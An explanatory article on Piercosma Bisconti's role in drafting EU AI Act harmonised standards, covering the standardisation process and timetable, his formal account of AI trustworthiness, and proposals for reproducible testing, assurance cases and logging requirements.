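# Piercosma Bisconti on harmonised standards for the EU AI Act

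## Who Bisconti is and how a European standard gets legal force

Piercosma Bisconti is an Italian philosopher of technology who helps write the technical standards for the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Official listings mostly give his full surname, Bisconti Lucidi. He has a doctorate in the ethics of technology from the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa. According to a biography by OpenWebSearch.eu, a European research project on web search, he has also worked as an ethics officer at the European Research Council Executive Agency, which manages EU research grants, and as ethics manager on several EU-funded projects. He has done research at CINI, the consortium of Italian universities for computer science, and co-founded the company DEXAI. His recent papers list him under DEXAI and Sapienza University of Rome rather than Sant'Anna.

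Bisconti's early research was about social robots and trust. Since then he has put much of his effort into one standard, the "AI trustworthiness framework" that he and others are drafting. StandICT.eu, an EU programme that pays experts to work on standards, lists five fellowship proposals on his profile, *Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi*, all for this framework. In one, he describes the job as "translating high-level legal obligations into concrete, auditable technical requirements".

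The AI Act needs that translation because its duties are so general. AI systems in uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring or medical devices, must be accurate and robust, keep logs and allow human oversight. But an engineer cannot test whether a system is robust without knowing what it must withstand and how much, and an auditor cannot fail it for poor logs without some idea of what good logs contain. EU law leaves this detail to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the European Commission requests to support a particular law and then cites in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

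### From a request to the Official Journal

Every harmonised standard starts with a request from the European Commission. For the AI Act, the Commission sent its request in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, the two associations through which national standards bodies write European standards. Their members come from 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards that fit the request, but existing ones often don't fit. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management, differs in its goals and definitions from the quality management system in the Act, so the Commission asked for a new standard.

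JTC 21, the joint technical committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join through their national standards body. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to run for people who want a say in the standards. Commission officials attend the meetings and monitor whether the drafts stay in line with the Act, but they do not write them.

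Once a working group has settled on a text, JTC 21 sends it to public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment through the national body, and the national bodies vote. The first of the requested standards to reach enquiry, on quality management for AI providers, failed in January 2026 because too few national members voted for it and their votes also fell short when weighted by population. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports 1,288 comments on that draft and a five-day meeting in London to go through the disputed ones. The standard came out later in the year as EN 18286. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), on Luxembourg's standards portal, lists it as published in July, while the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, puts publication in October.

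Each candidate standard also has an annex that maps its clauses to articles of the law, and the Commission cannot cite a standard without one. The logging draft of May 2026, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, includes this table as Annex ZA at the back. A warning at the front says that the document is not a European Standard and may change without notice. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft, which has no legal effect, even though a vendor's brochure may imply otherwise by claiming to meet "prEN 18229".

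After the enquiry the national bodies normally hold a formal vote on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC publish it. Publication alone gives the standard no special standing under the AI Act. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission must verify that a standard satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover before citing it. For the AI standards, the Commission promised a check before the enquiry as well. In one such early review, in late 2025, it found enough problems in the working draft on cybersecurity that the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite.

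A standard gets legal force only when it is cited in the Official Journal, but people call it a "harmonised standard" much earlier. The Parliament's researchers, for instance, use the term for EN 18286, though they report its publication and mention no citation.

### What the presumption does for a provider

If a product follows a cited harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission explains this "presumption of conformity" as a shift in the burden of proof. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and an authority thinks its logs are not detailed enough. If the company has followed a cited logging standard, the authority has to show that the system breaks the law. Otherwise, the company has to argue from the Act's text alone that its logging is good enough.

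The presumption covers only the requirements listed in the annex, so a company that fully follows a logging standard gains no presumption that its system meets the robustness requirements. An authority can also rebut the presumption. The company must still go through conformity assessment, in which the provider or an outside body checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The standard provides criteria for that check. Using the standard is voluntary, and a provider may show compliance in some other way, but will probably spend more on legal fees.

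Small companies feel that cost most, as Bisconti stresses in his fellowship proposals. He expects a common standard to spare them "ad hoc legal interpretation and external consultancy", and to stop two auditors from reaching opposite verdicts on the same system. That seems plausible, but applicants for funding have a reason to emphasise benefits, and he wrote the proposals before anyone had assessed a system against the finished text.

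None of this applies to large language models as such, which fall under the AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models usable for many tasks. Their providers can show compliance through the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission has endorsed. The Commission calls the Code and the standards similar practical tools, which may be why people mix them up, but the Code gives no presumption of conformity. Under the Act, harmonised standards could give general-purpose models that presumption too, but none exist for these models. The European Parliament reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any. So if the software that ranks job applicants runs on another company's language model, the model's developer uses the Code, while the software's seller, for whom Bisconti's framework is intended, uses the harmonised standards.

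### One document becomes five

According to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, the framework, numbered prEN 18229, covers five of the ten items in the Commission's request: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Articles 12 to 15 of the Act deal with these subjects and with cybersecurity, which has its own standard. prEN 18229 is a horizontal standard, meaning it applies to AI systems in every sector.

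The trustworthiness framework began as a single document. DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of its project to 20 March 2024 in *AI trustworthiness framework*. The plan then was to set high-level requirements and provide a method for adapting them to particular sectors and users. National experts had until 10 December 2024 to comment on a working draft. StandICT.eu's call for comments, *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework*, describes the framework as an entry point to the more detailed standards on each subject.

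The trustworthiness framework was then split into parts in stages. In May 2025 DIN opened a separate project for a Part 2 on accuracy and robustness. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), the entry for Part 1 from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), covers logging, transparency and human oversight together. JTC 21 planned to send both parts to enquiry in January and February 2026, but missed both dates. On 11 March 2026 ISS approved a project for a new Part 3 called "Transparency and human oversight". By July the Luxembourg list had logging, transparency and human oversight as three separate parts and did not include accuracy or robustness. On 4 August DIN opened projects for those two as Parts 4 and 5.

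"Part 2" refers to accuracy and robustness in documents up to early 2026, and to transparency in later ones. DIN still lists the old title above the new abstract.

| Part | Subject | Article of the AI Act | Latest stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | 12 | Went to enquiry on 28 May 2026; planned publication 30 May 2027 | CEN |
| 2 | Transparency | 13 | German draft due in January 2027 | DIN |
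| 3 | Human oversight | 14 | German enquiry from August to 7 October 2026 | DIN |
| 4 | Accuracy | 15 | German project opened 4 August 2026; no draft listed | DIN |
| 5 | Robustness | 15 | German project opened 4 August 2026; no draft listed | DIN |

Some text may already exist for the items in the last two rows. Ilyes Azouani, who directs an AI testing laboratory in France, reports in StandICT.eu's *Ilyes AZOUANI* that he is revising comments on Part 5. Still, the split let logging go ahead without waiting for the rest.

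Who led this work is less clear than the short biographies suggest. OpenWebSearch.eu calls Bisconti "project leader" of the whole framework, which fits the period when it was a single document. StandICT.eu lists him as "chair", but this does not mean chair of JTC 21 and is probably weak evidence of his role in any one draft. StandICT.eu seems to assign each person a fixed role and repeat it wherever their name appears, since its page for Part 4, *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists three different people as "convenor".

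Luca Nannini, an expert at Piccadilly Labs in Spain, gives a more specific account on StandICT.eu's *Luca Nannini* page. One entry describes editing the old Part 2, on accuracy and robustness. In another, from after the split into five parts, Nannini reports leading Part 2 (now transparency), Part 4 and Part 5, and co-leading Part 3. The only part Nannini does not claim to lead or co-lead is Part 1, on logging. StandICT.eu lists Bisconti among the experts on Part 1. It also lists Bisconti for Part 2, again with the word "chair", which seems to conflict with Nannini's report of leading that part.

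Bisconti most likely led the framework while it was a single text, and Nannini took on most of the parts as it was split up. Bisconti may well still lead the logging part, though his listing there shows only that he is involved. Both accounts come largely from the two men's own profiles. It is fair to call Bisconti a project leader in JTC 21, but not to credit him with the current five-part series.

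### The timetable

The standards are very late. The Commission first wanted them by April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2025, and JTC 21 missed both dates. At the Copenhagen meeting, Commission representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise.

By then CEN and CENELEC had already intervened. Their technical boards met on 14–16 October 2025 and adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls an exceptional package of measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, then pass them to the working groups for final comments. A draft that did well at enquiry would skip the formal vote.

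Skipping the vote saves time, but the October measures also defer comments from the enquiry, which normally lead to changes before publication, to the next version of the standard. JTC 21 is to start work on that version right after publishing the current one. If a country votes yes with serious reservations, the text will be published without addressing them, and companies can rely on that text if the Commission cites it.

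The EU's legislators, meanwhile, moved the deadline for companies. The rules for high-risk systems were to apply two or three years after the Act's adoption in 2024, as JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research centre, explains. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie their start to the availability of standards and other support. The amending law that followed, Regulation 2026/1744 or the "Digital Omnibus on AI", names the missing standards as one reason for postponement. The European Parliament dates its adoption to 29 May 2026 and gives these dates as now in force:

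- 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and education;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already fall under the EU product laws listed in Annex I.

Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo doubts that the extra time solves much. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The duties stay the same and only apply later. But time was what the standards lacked, so the postponement does help them.

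It may still not be enough. The logging part is planned for publication on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk rules apply, and the Commission has to complete its review in that time. The parts on accuracy and robustness are further behind. If the Commission has not cited them by 2 December 2027, a company that sells hiring software will still have to make its system accurate and robust, and will have to prove that it is without the presumption of conformity.

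## What makes a machine trustworthy: from social robots to a formal account

The framework that Bisconti helped draft has "trustworthiness" in its title, a word that standards committees use to cover accuracy, robustness, transparency and much else. He came to the subject from research on social robots, which are meant to interact with people socially, for example by talking with them or keeping them company. He studied how people respond to these machines, and people's responses make up half of the definition of trustworthiness that he later proposed.

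### Habits learned from a robot

Some of Bisconti's early papers are about sex robots. Critics of these robots feared that people who treat a humanlike robot as a thing will start to treat other people that way. The philosopher John Danaher set out their argument in steps: the robots represent objectionable sexual norms, this will have bad consequences, and so we should probably do something about it. In *Will Sexual Robots Modify Human Relationships?* (2021), Bisconti accepts the first step but objects that nobody has explained the second. The critics assumed that habits carry over from robots to people. But actors who play murderers do not become murderers, and according to some researchers, the wave of violence expected from violent video games never came.

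Bisconti's explanation is "objectual mediation", his term for the constraints that stand between a desire and its satisfaction. Sometimes the object itself imposes them, as when a thirsty person in the desert has to ration a single bottle of water. Social rules can also channel a desire, as boxing does with aggression. People may also act on a symbol instead of the real target, for instance by tearing up a photo of an ex-partner. Bisconti argues that the more mediation there is, the less likely the behaviour is to spread to other relationships.

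Sex robots are available on demand, like any object, but they also respond, like a person. Bisconti draws on the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott, who held that small children learn that other people are independent when those people don't give in to their demands. Because a sex robot always gives in, its users might become worse at handling frustration and expect other people to be just as available. In 2021 Bisconti thought the robots were still too crude for this to be likely, but he expected engineers to fix that. He suggested keeping the robots in special venues rather than private homes, and giving them a consent module that stops the interaction if the user turns violent.

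The theory does explain the actor, which the critics' version could not. But mediation is too easy to find after the fact. When football fans fight outside the stadium, Bisconti says the rivalry has stopped being symbolic. If they had gone home quietly, he could have said that the game had channelled their aggression. Unless someone can measure mediation beforehand, the theory rules out very little.

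Massa, Bisconti and Nardi (2022), in *The Psychological Implications of Companion Robots*, extend the argument to robots designed for emotional bonding, such as those for elderly people. They think such a robot "colludes" with its user's fantasies because it has no way to refuse them. They also propose testing whether a robot that always goes along with its user makes that user worse at coping with frustrating social situations. We would learn more from either result than from another example from the theatre. In the proposed test, people interact with NAO, a humanoid robot, while sensors record their stress.

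Routledge, the publisher of Bisconti's book *Hybrid Societies* (2024), describes it as a theory of "socio-technical change" that covers how far social robots will modify social systems and how they will affect human relationships. The book draws on psychoanalysis and on actor-network theory, which treats objects as well as people as participants in social life. Routledge also says the book offers a new way to judge whether a social robot is effective. That probably means giving up human likeness as the standard, since one chapter is titled "Beyond anthropomorphic interactions". A 2023 paper by Bisconti, listed on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, also questions the assumption that robots become more social as they become more humanlike.

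### From odd gestures to trust

The link to trustworthiness comes from another paper on robots, *How Robots’ Unintentional Metacommunication Affects Human-Robot Interactions* (Bisconti, 2021). Bisconti argues that when a robot can't smile, people interpret the missing smile, perhaps as a refusal to be friendly, whereas engineers tend to think the robot is just a little less interactive. People make allowances for an obvious machine, but he expects them to make fewer as robots become more humanlike. Whether behaviour seems odd therefore depends on what the observer expected.

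In *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness*, Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues (2024) develop this idea into a general definition. They start from the definition used by ISO, the international standards body, which calls trustworthiness the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable manner". They prefer "attribute" to "ability", because an ability belongs to the system alone while an observer has to assign an attribute. In their version, people attribute trustworthiness to a system when it meets their expectations.

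On this account, trustworthiness has two components. *Intrinsic trustworthiness* is the share of the qualities needed for a task that the system has. For a robot that pours water, these include computer vision and an arm that can grip and move a glass. *Perceived trustworthiness* is what an observer concludes from watching the robot. The observer can't inspect the vision system but has a mental model of how the pouring should look, based on the robot's appearance, past encounters with it and how people usually pour. If the arm moves smoothly, the observer feels less uncertain and infers that the robot has the qualities it needs. Jerky movements have the opposite effect, even if the robot never spills.

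Bisconti and his co-authors think three features of a system mainly shape this uncertainty:

- **Transparency** is how much people know about the way the system works. It usually helps, though the authors cite experiments in which too much information reduced trust.
- **Agency locus** is whether the system's behaviour seems to come from human programmers or from the machine itself. People find it easier to imagine how a human-made set of rules works.
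- **Human oversight** reassures users because they find the person in charge easier to predict than the machine.

Personality matters too, as does a person's general tendency to trust.

### The formula

The authors then put all this into a formula for overall trustworthiness, T:

T = 1 / (1 + |Tᵢ − Tₚ|)

Tᵢ is intrinsic trustworthiness and Tₚ is perceived trustworthiness. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. The two components are:

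Tᵢ = Q / Q_total

Tₚ = (B / φ) × u, where u = exp(−γ × |B − φ|)

Q_total is the number of qualities the task requires, and Q is the number of those that the system has. B is the behaviour the observer sees, which researchers might score with questionnaires or focus groups. φ (phi) is the behaviour the observer expects. It depends on transparency (L), agency locus (A), human oversight (H) and the observer's personal traits (M), although the authors leave M out when they calculate u.

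The factor u equals 1 when the observed behaviour exactly matches the expected behaviour, and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows, at a rate set by the constant γ (gamma). The paper's name for u, "perceived uncertainty", is confusing because u rises as the observer becomes more certain. "Confidence" would be a better name. Poor behaviour reduces Tₚ through both the ratio B/φ and u.

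Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose pouring water takes ten qualities, the observer expects behaviour worth 10 points, and γ is 0.1.

| Invented robot | Tᵢ | B | u | Tₚ | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable but jerky | 0.8 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Capable and fairly smooth | 0.8 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Capable and exactly as expected | 0.8 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Mostly broken, and looks it | 0.1 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.99 |

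The first two rows behave as intended. The jerky robot has the same qualities as the smooth one, but the observer underrates it, so its score drops. The third row works as a warning against overtrust, because the observer fully trusts a robot that lacks two of the ten qualities. But the broken robot, which can hardly pour water, scores as well as the best one. Everyone can see that it works badly, and the formula gives a higher score when the observer's judgement matches the robot's actual qualities.

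So T measures how well people's impressions match the facts, which is worth knowing but is not trustworthiness. The authors summarise their formula as saying that trustworthiness rises as behaviour comes closer to expectations. That is true of Tₚ, but not of T whenever people already overrate the system, because a more convincing performance then widens the gap between impressions and facts. T also never drops below 0.5 as long as both components lie between 0 and 1, so even a useless robot that everybody trusts completely scores 0.5. Reporting Tᵢ and Tₚ separately would be better.

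These quantities are hard to measure. The authors admit that there is no agreed list of the qualities that make up Q_total, and that the list changes with every use. Counting qualities also gives them all equal weight, so a robot that lacks an arm but has the other nine of its ten expected qualities would score 0.9. For perception, the authors do not specify how L, A, H and M combine into φ, or what γ should be. Different observers will also give different scores, as in the paper's example of a medical system from which doctors and patients want different things.

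Bisconti and his co-authors list most of these problems themselves. When their paper appeared, they had planned but not yet run experiments that vary transparency, agency locus and oversight to see what changes people's uncertainty. Publishing an untested approach is common in the field. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences, including the one where Bisconti's paper appeared, and found that 34 did not explicitly verify or validate their approach. They also criticise researchers who confuse measuring trust, a state of mind, with measuring trustworthiness, a property of the system. Bisconti and his co-authors keep the two separate until the last step, where they subtract one from the other.

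### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to describe AI in terms of trust. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey the dispute and describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor" such as goodwill or commitment. You can feel betrayed and demand an apology if a friend gives away your secret, but you can only be disappointed if a lamp stops working. Sceptics think we can rely on AI systems, as we rely on a lamp, but cannot trust them. Ryan would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or drop the term altogether. Bryson worries that companies will blame their supposedly trustworthy machines to escape liability.

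This objection applies readily to the 2024 paper. It sets aside the usual model of trust between people, which includes benevolence, and its example of an expectation is that a dishwasher should clean the dishes. It stresses that trust involves uncertainty, but so does relying on an old car. The paper describes reliance and people's confidence in it.

In one defence of trust in AI, Ferrario and colleagues say that we trust a system once we rely on it without monitoring it. This definition fits the AI Act badly, because the Act requires logs and human oversight for the systems where trust matters most.

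Nickel's reply is better. Suppose a doctor lets an AI system estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery. She has handed over some of her discretion, and she believes both that the system will work and that it *ought* to. The people who made the system can have obligations to her, though the system itself can't. Durán and Pozzi point out that she then seems to be trusting the makers rather than the machine. This is hardly a drawback for regulation, because the law can hold a company to its obligations. It also answers Bryson's worry, provided the company stays liable.

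"Reliable" is also not enough, since hiring software could be perfectly reliable at reproducing a company's old prejudices. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* argues more generally that a purely epistemic notion of trust misses the values involved in designing and using AI. The paper defends keeping the term but treats trust in AI as distinct from trust between people. This approach seems right, and it would suit a standard, which doesn't need to settle whether software can betray anyone.

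### What carries over to the standards

Bisconti's 2026 white paper on standards does not cite the 2024 account, so the case for continuity rests on comparing the ideas. They overlap most clearly on context. In 2024 he and his co-authors wrote that intrinsic trustworthiness depends on the use, mentioned ISO's "profiles" as one way to handle this, and called on standards bodies to develop lists of qualities for particular contexts. Similarly, the original plan for the trustworthiness framework was to adapt general requirements to each sector. But many people who write standards think this way, and Bisconti may well have brought the idea from the committee to the 2024 paper.

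Like the observer in the robot example, auditors cannot see a property such as robustness directly and must infer it from test results and other signs. But an auditor's feeling of confidence should not decide the result, which is why the ISO definition includes the words "in a verifiable manner". Bisconti and his co-authors rewrote the definition without those words, and a standard has to restore them.

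Perceived trustworthiness is harder to apply in standards. In the formula, human oversight matters because it reassures people, but an employee who watches a screen without the power to stop the system might reassure them just as well. A standard on oversight has to address whether that employee can step in.

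## How a standard should turn legal duties into checks

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, a 2026 white paper by Bisconti and Marcello Galisai of Sapienza, suggests that a standard can require a screen on which operators see the main variables behind a decision, override the result and record what they did. An auditor can then test the override. The paper likewise breaks each of the AI Act's other duties into tasks, documents and checks that an outsider can repeat.

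### Why AI resists standardisation

A technical standard normally relies on a settled test method. If two laboratories drop the same model of bicycle helmet from the same height, they should get nearly the same result. Bisconti and Galisai give several reasons why AI is harder to test this way.

The most basic problem is that a model can give different outputs when it runs twice on the same input. Engineers can suppress this by fixing the random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices), the hardware and the software versions. But customers use the system on busy, distributed servers that keep changing, so a result from the fixed setup may not hold for them.

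Providers also rarely control all their data. Many use data that other companies collected, or open data with incomplete documentation. Requiring full control would shut out legitimate products, but a standard that ignored data could not ensure trustworthy behaviour. Bisconti and his co-authors want standards to require more evidence when the risk is higher.

Evaluation methods are immature too. Models can often score well on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, through superficial pattern matching, and a small shift in the data can cut their scores sharply. Bias and manipulation depend on context, so no single score can measure them. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want families of tests, including attacks by "red teams" who try to make the system misbehave. These are harder to write into a standard, because separate laboratories must get similar results from tests that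 also need updating to cover new attacks.

Even a good test result goes out of date because providers retrain their models and conditions of use change. Repeating every test after every update would cost too much, so a standard has to specify what software can monitor continuously, what needs periodic testing, and which changes require a full reassessment.

Finally, for many AI systems, nobody can explain the inner workings well enough to prove to engineers that the system is safe, so the evidence has to come from tests and statistics. Bisconti and Galisai would organise this evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to the evidence for it.

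Immature evaluation methods seem the most serious of these problems, because a company can pay for more test runs or keep better records of its data, but it can't run a valid test if nobody has invented one.

Bisconti had already listed four challenges in slides for a talk in Rome (Bisconti Lucidi, 2024): writing common requirements for very different sectors, regulating AI like a product, handling conflicts between requirements such as privacy and accuracy, and fitting the Act together with sector rules such as those for medical devices. The white paper covers sectors at length but doesn't address conflicts between requirements, and this gap matters for logs.

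### Who sets the threshold

AI is usually one component of a larger system. In the white paper's example, a model predicts when equipment will fail, and the danger depends on how operators interpret the warnings, how maintenance schedules change and whether false alarms lead people to ignore the system. An error rate that is fine for moderating online content would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

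A horizontal standard can't set thresholds that make sense in every sector. Bisconti and Galisai want it to define families of tests and leave "hooks" where a sectoral profile adds the thresholds. For example, a horizontal standard might describe how to test a model on unfamiliar data. A profile for clinical triage would then set a minimum sensitivity (the share of urgent patients the tool catches) and specificity (the share of non-urgent patients it correctly classes as non-urgent). A rail profile could use the same tests with different limits, which would let laboratories reuse their tools and expertise.

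The 2024 JRC brief also warned that horizontal standards may be unable to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every system. But its solution was for providers to choose their own and show that the choice is appropriate. Profiles have an advantage over this approach because they would take the choice away from the company that benefits from a low threshold.

None of the ten items in the Commission's request is a sectoral profile, and Bisconti and Galisai don't say who should write these profiles or by when. They suggest that when nobody knows the right threshold, the system should be released in stages, with safeguards and close monitoring. But a high-risk system has to meet the Act's requirements before it goes on the market, so even the first stage needs some threshold.

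Without profiles, standards may end up certifying paperwork. For example, the draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to establish objective criteria for which risks are acceptable but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to *AI Risk Management*, a listing by the standards seller iTeh. One company could allow its triage tool to miss 5% of urgent patients and another could allow 15%, and both could follow the standard.

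The draft does limit this freedom. Providers must take the state of the art into account, and an annex deals with the evidence behind their criteria. If competing tools miss 5%, an auditor has grounds to reject one that misses 15%. This works less well for a new kind of product with no competitors.

The European Commission seems to share the worry. Its checklist for reviewing harmonised standards includes the criteria that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. About a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025, and one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

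Yet the first AI Act standard to gain legal force covers company procedures. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the quality management standard as the first publication in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, reports that the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, which may be why the Parliament's briefing dates its publication to October. The Act requires a quality management system, but a company with exemplary procedures could still sell a poor triage tool, and the standards needed to identify such a tool are not finished.

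### From hazards to an assurance case

Bisconti and Galisai propose a scheme that is mostly ordinary safety engineering, as they admit. For a hypothetical tool that sorts emergency patients by urgency, the provider first declares what the tool is for, under what conditions it works, and how people might foreseeably misuse it. It then lists the hazards, including faulty functions, bad data, interactions with staff and deliberate attacks. One hazard might be that the tool classifies a patient with sepsis as able to wait.

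For each class of hazard, the provider chooses controls, plans how to check them and makes someone responsible. Here the control could be an alert for a nurse to review any low-priority patient with abnormal blood pressure. *Verification* checks the product, for example whether the alert appears when it should. *Validation* checks whether the product suits its purpose, for example whether nurses on a busy night act on the alert.

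Nobody knows how likely each failure is with a new kind of model, so Bisconti and his co-authors suggest building scenarios around known types of failure. Providers would also use a regularly updated library of simulated threats, and a team independent of the developers would attack the system.

The results go into the assurance case. The case would cite the test reports and the records of nurses' reviews to support the claim that the tool rarely leaves urgent patients waiting, and would state how much risk remains. After release, monitoring and logs add to the evidence. The provider must update the case after retraining the model or changing its data, and when the conditions of use change.

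The provider also has to write down in advance which changes will trigger a new evaluation. This is one of the best ideas in the scheme, because a company that has just finished an expensive update has a strong incentive to call the change minor. The triage company might commit to a full retest whenever it retrains the model or the model's monthly sensitivity falls below 0.91. But Bisconti and Galisai don't specify what the rule must contain, so a company could write a very lenient one.

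They also report no trial of the scheme. They call it demanding but feasible, without showing how long an assurance case takes to write, what it costs a small company, or whether two auditors would reach the same verdict on it. The last question matters most, since consistent verdicts are a major reason to have a standard. It would be fairly easy to answer by giving the same file to several auditors and comparing their decisions.

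### When a test counts as reproducible

Bisconti and Galisai define reproducibility as "stability of measured properties under controlled variation". Individual outputs may differ between runs, as long as the measured property stays within bounds declared beforehand. An auditor who insisted on identical outputs would have to fail many good systems whose outputs vary.

A laboratory would fix the seeds and software versions and take a baseline measurement. It would then vary the conditions in ways that resemble real use, and report how much the result changes across runs and hardware set-ups. The provider would supply a packaged test environment and a list of the components that behave randomly, so that others could repeat the test.

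Suppose the invented triage tool scores a sensitivity of 0.93, 0.92, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.91 in five runs. The clinical profile requires at least 0.90, and the provider has declared that results will stay within 0.02 of 0.93. All five results meet both conditions. Their mean is 0.926, and the spread between runs gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean of about 0.91 to 0.94, so the tool passes so far.

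The laboratory then alters the inputs slightly, perhaps by rounding the blood pressure readings or misspelling a symptom, and sensitivity falls to 0.86. The tool would now miss 140 of every 1,000 urgent patients instead of about 74. The new sensitivity is outside the declared bounds and below the profile's minimum, so the tool fails, though it would have passed if an auditor had only repeated the original test.

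The declared bounds are a weak point. If the provider had allowed a variation of 0.08, a score of 0.86 would count as stable. So would 0.60, if the tool scored 0.60 every time. The profile's minimum rules out both cases only if it applies to altered inputs as well as clean ones. Bisconti and Galisai also don't say who should decide which alterations are realistic, but it shouldn't be the provider alone.

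The confidence interval also describes only the variation between runs on the same patients. If the test included only 200 urgent patients, chance differences in which patients were included would add an uncertainty of about 0.04 either way, and the tool's true sensitivity could well be below 0.90. The authors want laboratories to separate these sources of error, but they don't specify whether the mean, the worst run or the bottom of the interval has to clear the threshold. A profile would need to specify this.

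A standard would also do better to use "reproducibility" for agreement between laboratories and "robustness" for how well the tool performs on altered inputs. If a second laboratory repeats the altered test and also gets 0.86, the test is reproducible in the usual sense, but the tool isn't robust. The Commission's checklist also requires reproducible tests, presumably in the usual sense. If a standard confuses the two terms, a provider could dismiss the 0.86 as a measurement error when it is evidence that the product is faulty.

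### What the logging draft requires

This scheme can be compared with the May 2026 draft on logging, prEN 18229-1. The legal duty, set out in the European Commission's *Article 12*, is that high-risk systems must allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, with a level of traceability that suits their purpose.

CEN's draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that doesn't happen. For example, it is an event if a blood test result arrives and the triage tool doesn't update the patient's priority as it should. Changes in inputs, accuracy, security status and data quality are also events.

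Nobody could use a log of everything, so the provider has to select events and keep reassessing the selection. The draft organises them by what they are for:

- analysing hazardous situations;
- spotting a possible "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change after release that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose;
- monitoring the product after it goes on the market;
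- helping deployers, the organisations that use the system, to monitor its operation.

The provider must also decide how much traceability the system needs, using a table of questions about possible harm. The first is whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace it to its source. A patient whom the triage tool wrongly sends home may not get seriously ill for weeks, so deleting the logs after seven days would break the rule. The white paper calls for requirements like this one, which adapt to the risk and which an auditor can still check.

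Extra logging rules apply to remote biometric identification, which means identifying people by comparing them with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association VDE, lists the minimum the Act requires to be logged: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. CEN's draft has a clause on each. It defines "operational use" as a continuous period in which the system is active, so a full day of scanning by a camera at a railway station might count as a single use.

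Bisconti and Galisai would also log the threshold for declaring a match. This is a good addition because an operator who lowers the threshold will get more false matches, and an investigator who doesn't know the setting can't tell why the police stopped the wrong person.

The draft also covers what providers must put in their technical documentation and in the instructions for deployers. An annex maps the draft's clauses to the Act. Bisconti and Galisai want this mapping to be precise for every clause, because vagueness weakens the presumption of conformity and makes lawsuits more likely. They write that independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping, but the Commission has decided to use its own staff for the AI standards.

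References between the standards need the same care. The risk management draft, also from May 2026, still cites Part 1 by its old title, "Logging, transparency and human oversight". A reader who follows that reference for the rules on oversight will find only rules on logging. Editors can easily correct this, but the Commission had already named the interplay between standards as a main problem in its February 2025 review.

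### A fixed format or a flexible one

The white paper and the draft differ most on log format. Bisconti and Galisai want tamper-proof logs with synchronised clocks and a defined structure that includes inputs, outputs, the model's confidence and version, its data sources, and any outside tools it used. Assessors could then read the logs without asking the provider to interpret them.

*AI system logging*, an early proposal to JTC 21 on the website of BSI, the British standards body, had a similar aim. It called for machine-readable formats, ideally with open-source software, so that companies could automate part of the assessment and small ones could save money.

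The later drafts are more flexible. prEN 18229-1 refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the international standard as supplying the technical specification and the European one as connecting it to the law. According to VDE, the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires details such as error codes and timestamps but no fixed format, and it offers a sample data structure that companies can adapt.

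Some flexibility in log formats is unavoidable, because a triage tool and a face recognition camera produce very different data. But if every provider designs its own format, auditors will depend on providers to explain their logs. The JRC suggests a minimum set of common fields, such as timestamps, versions and user decisions, which seems the best compromise. Providers could add any other fields their systems need.

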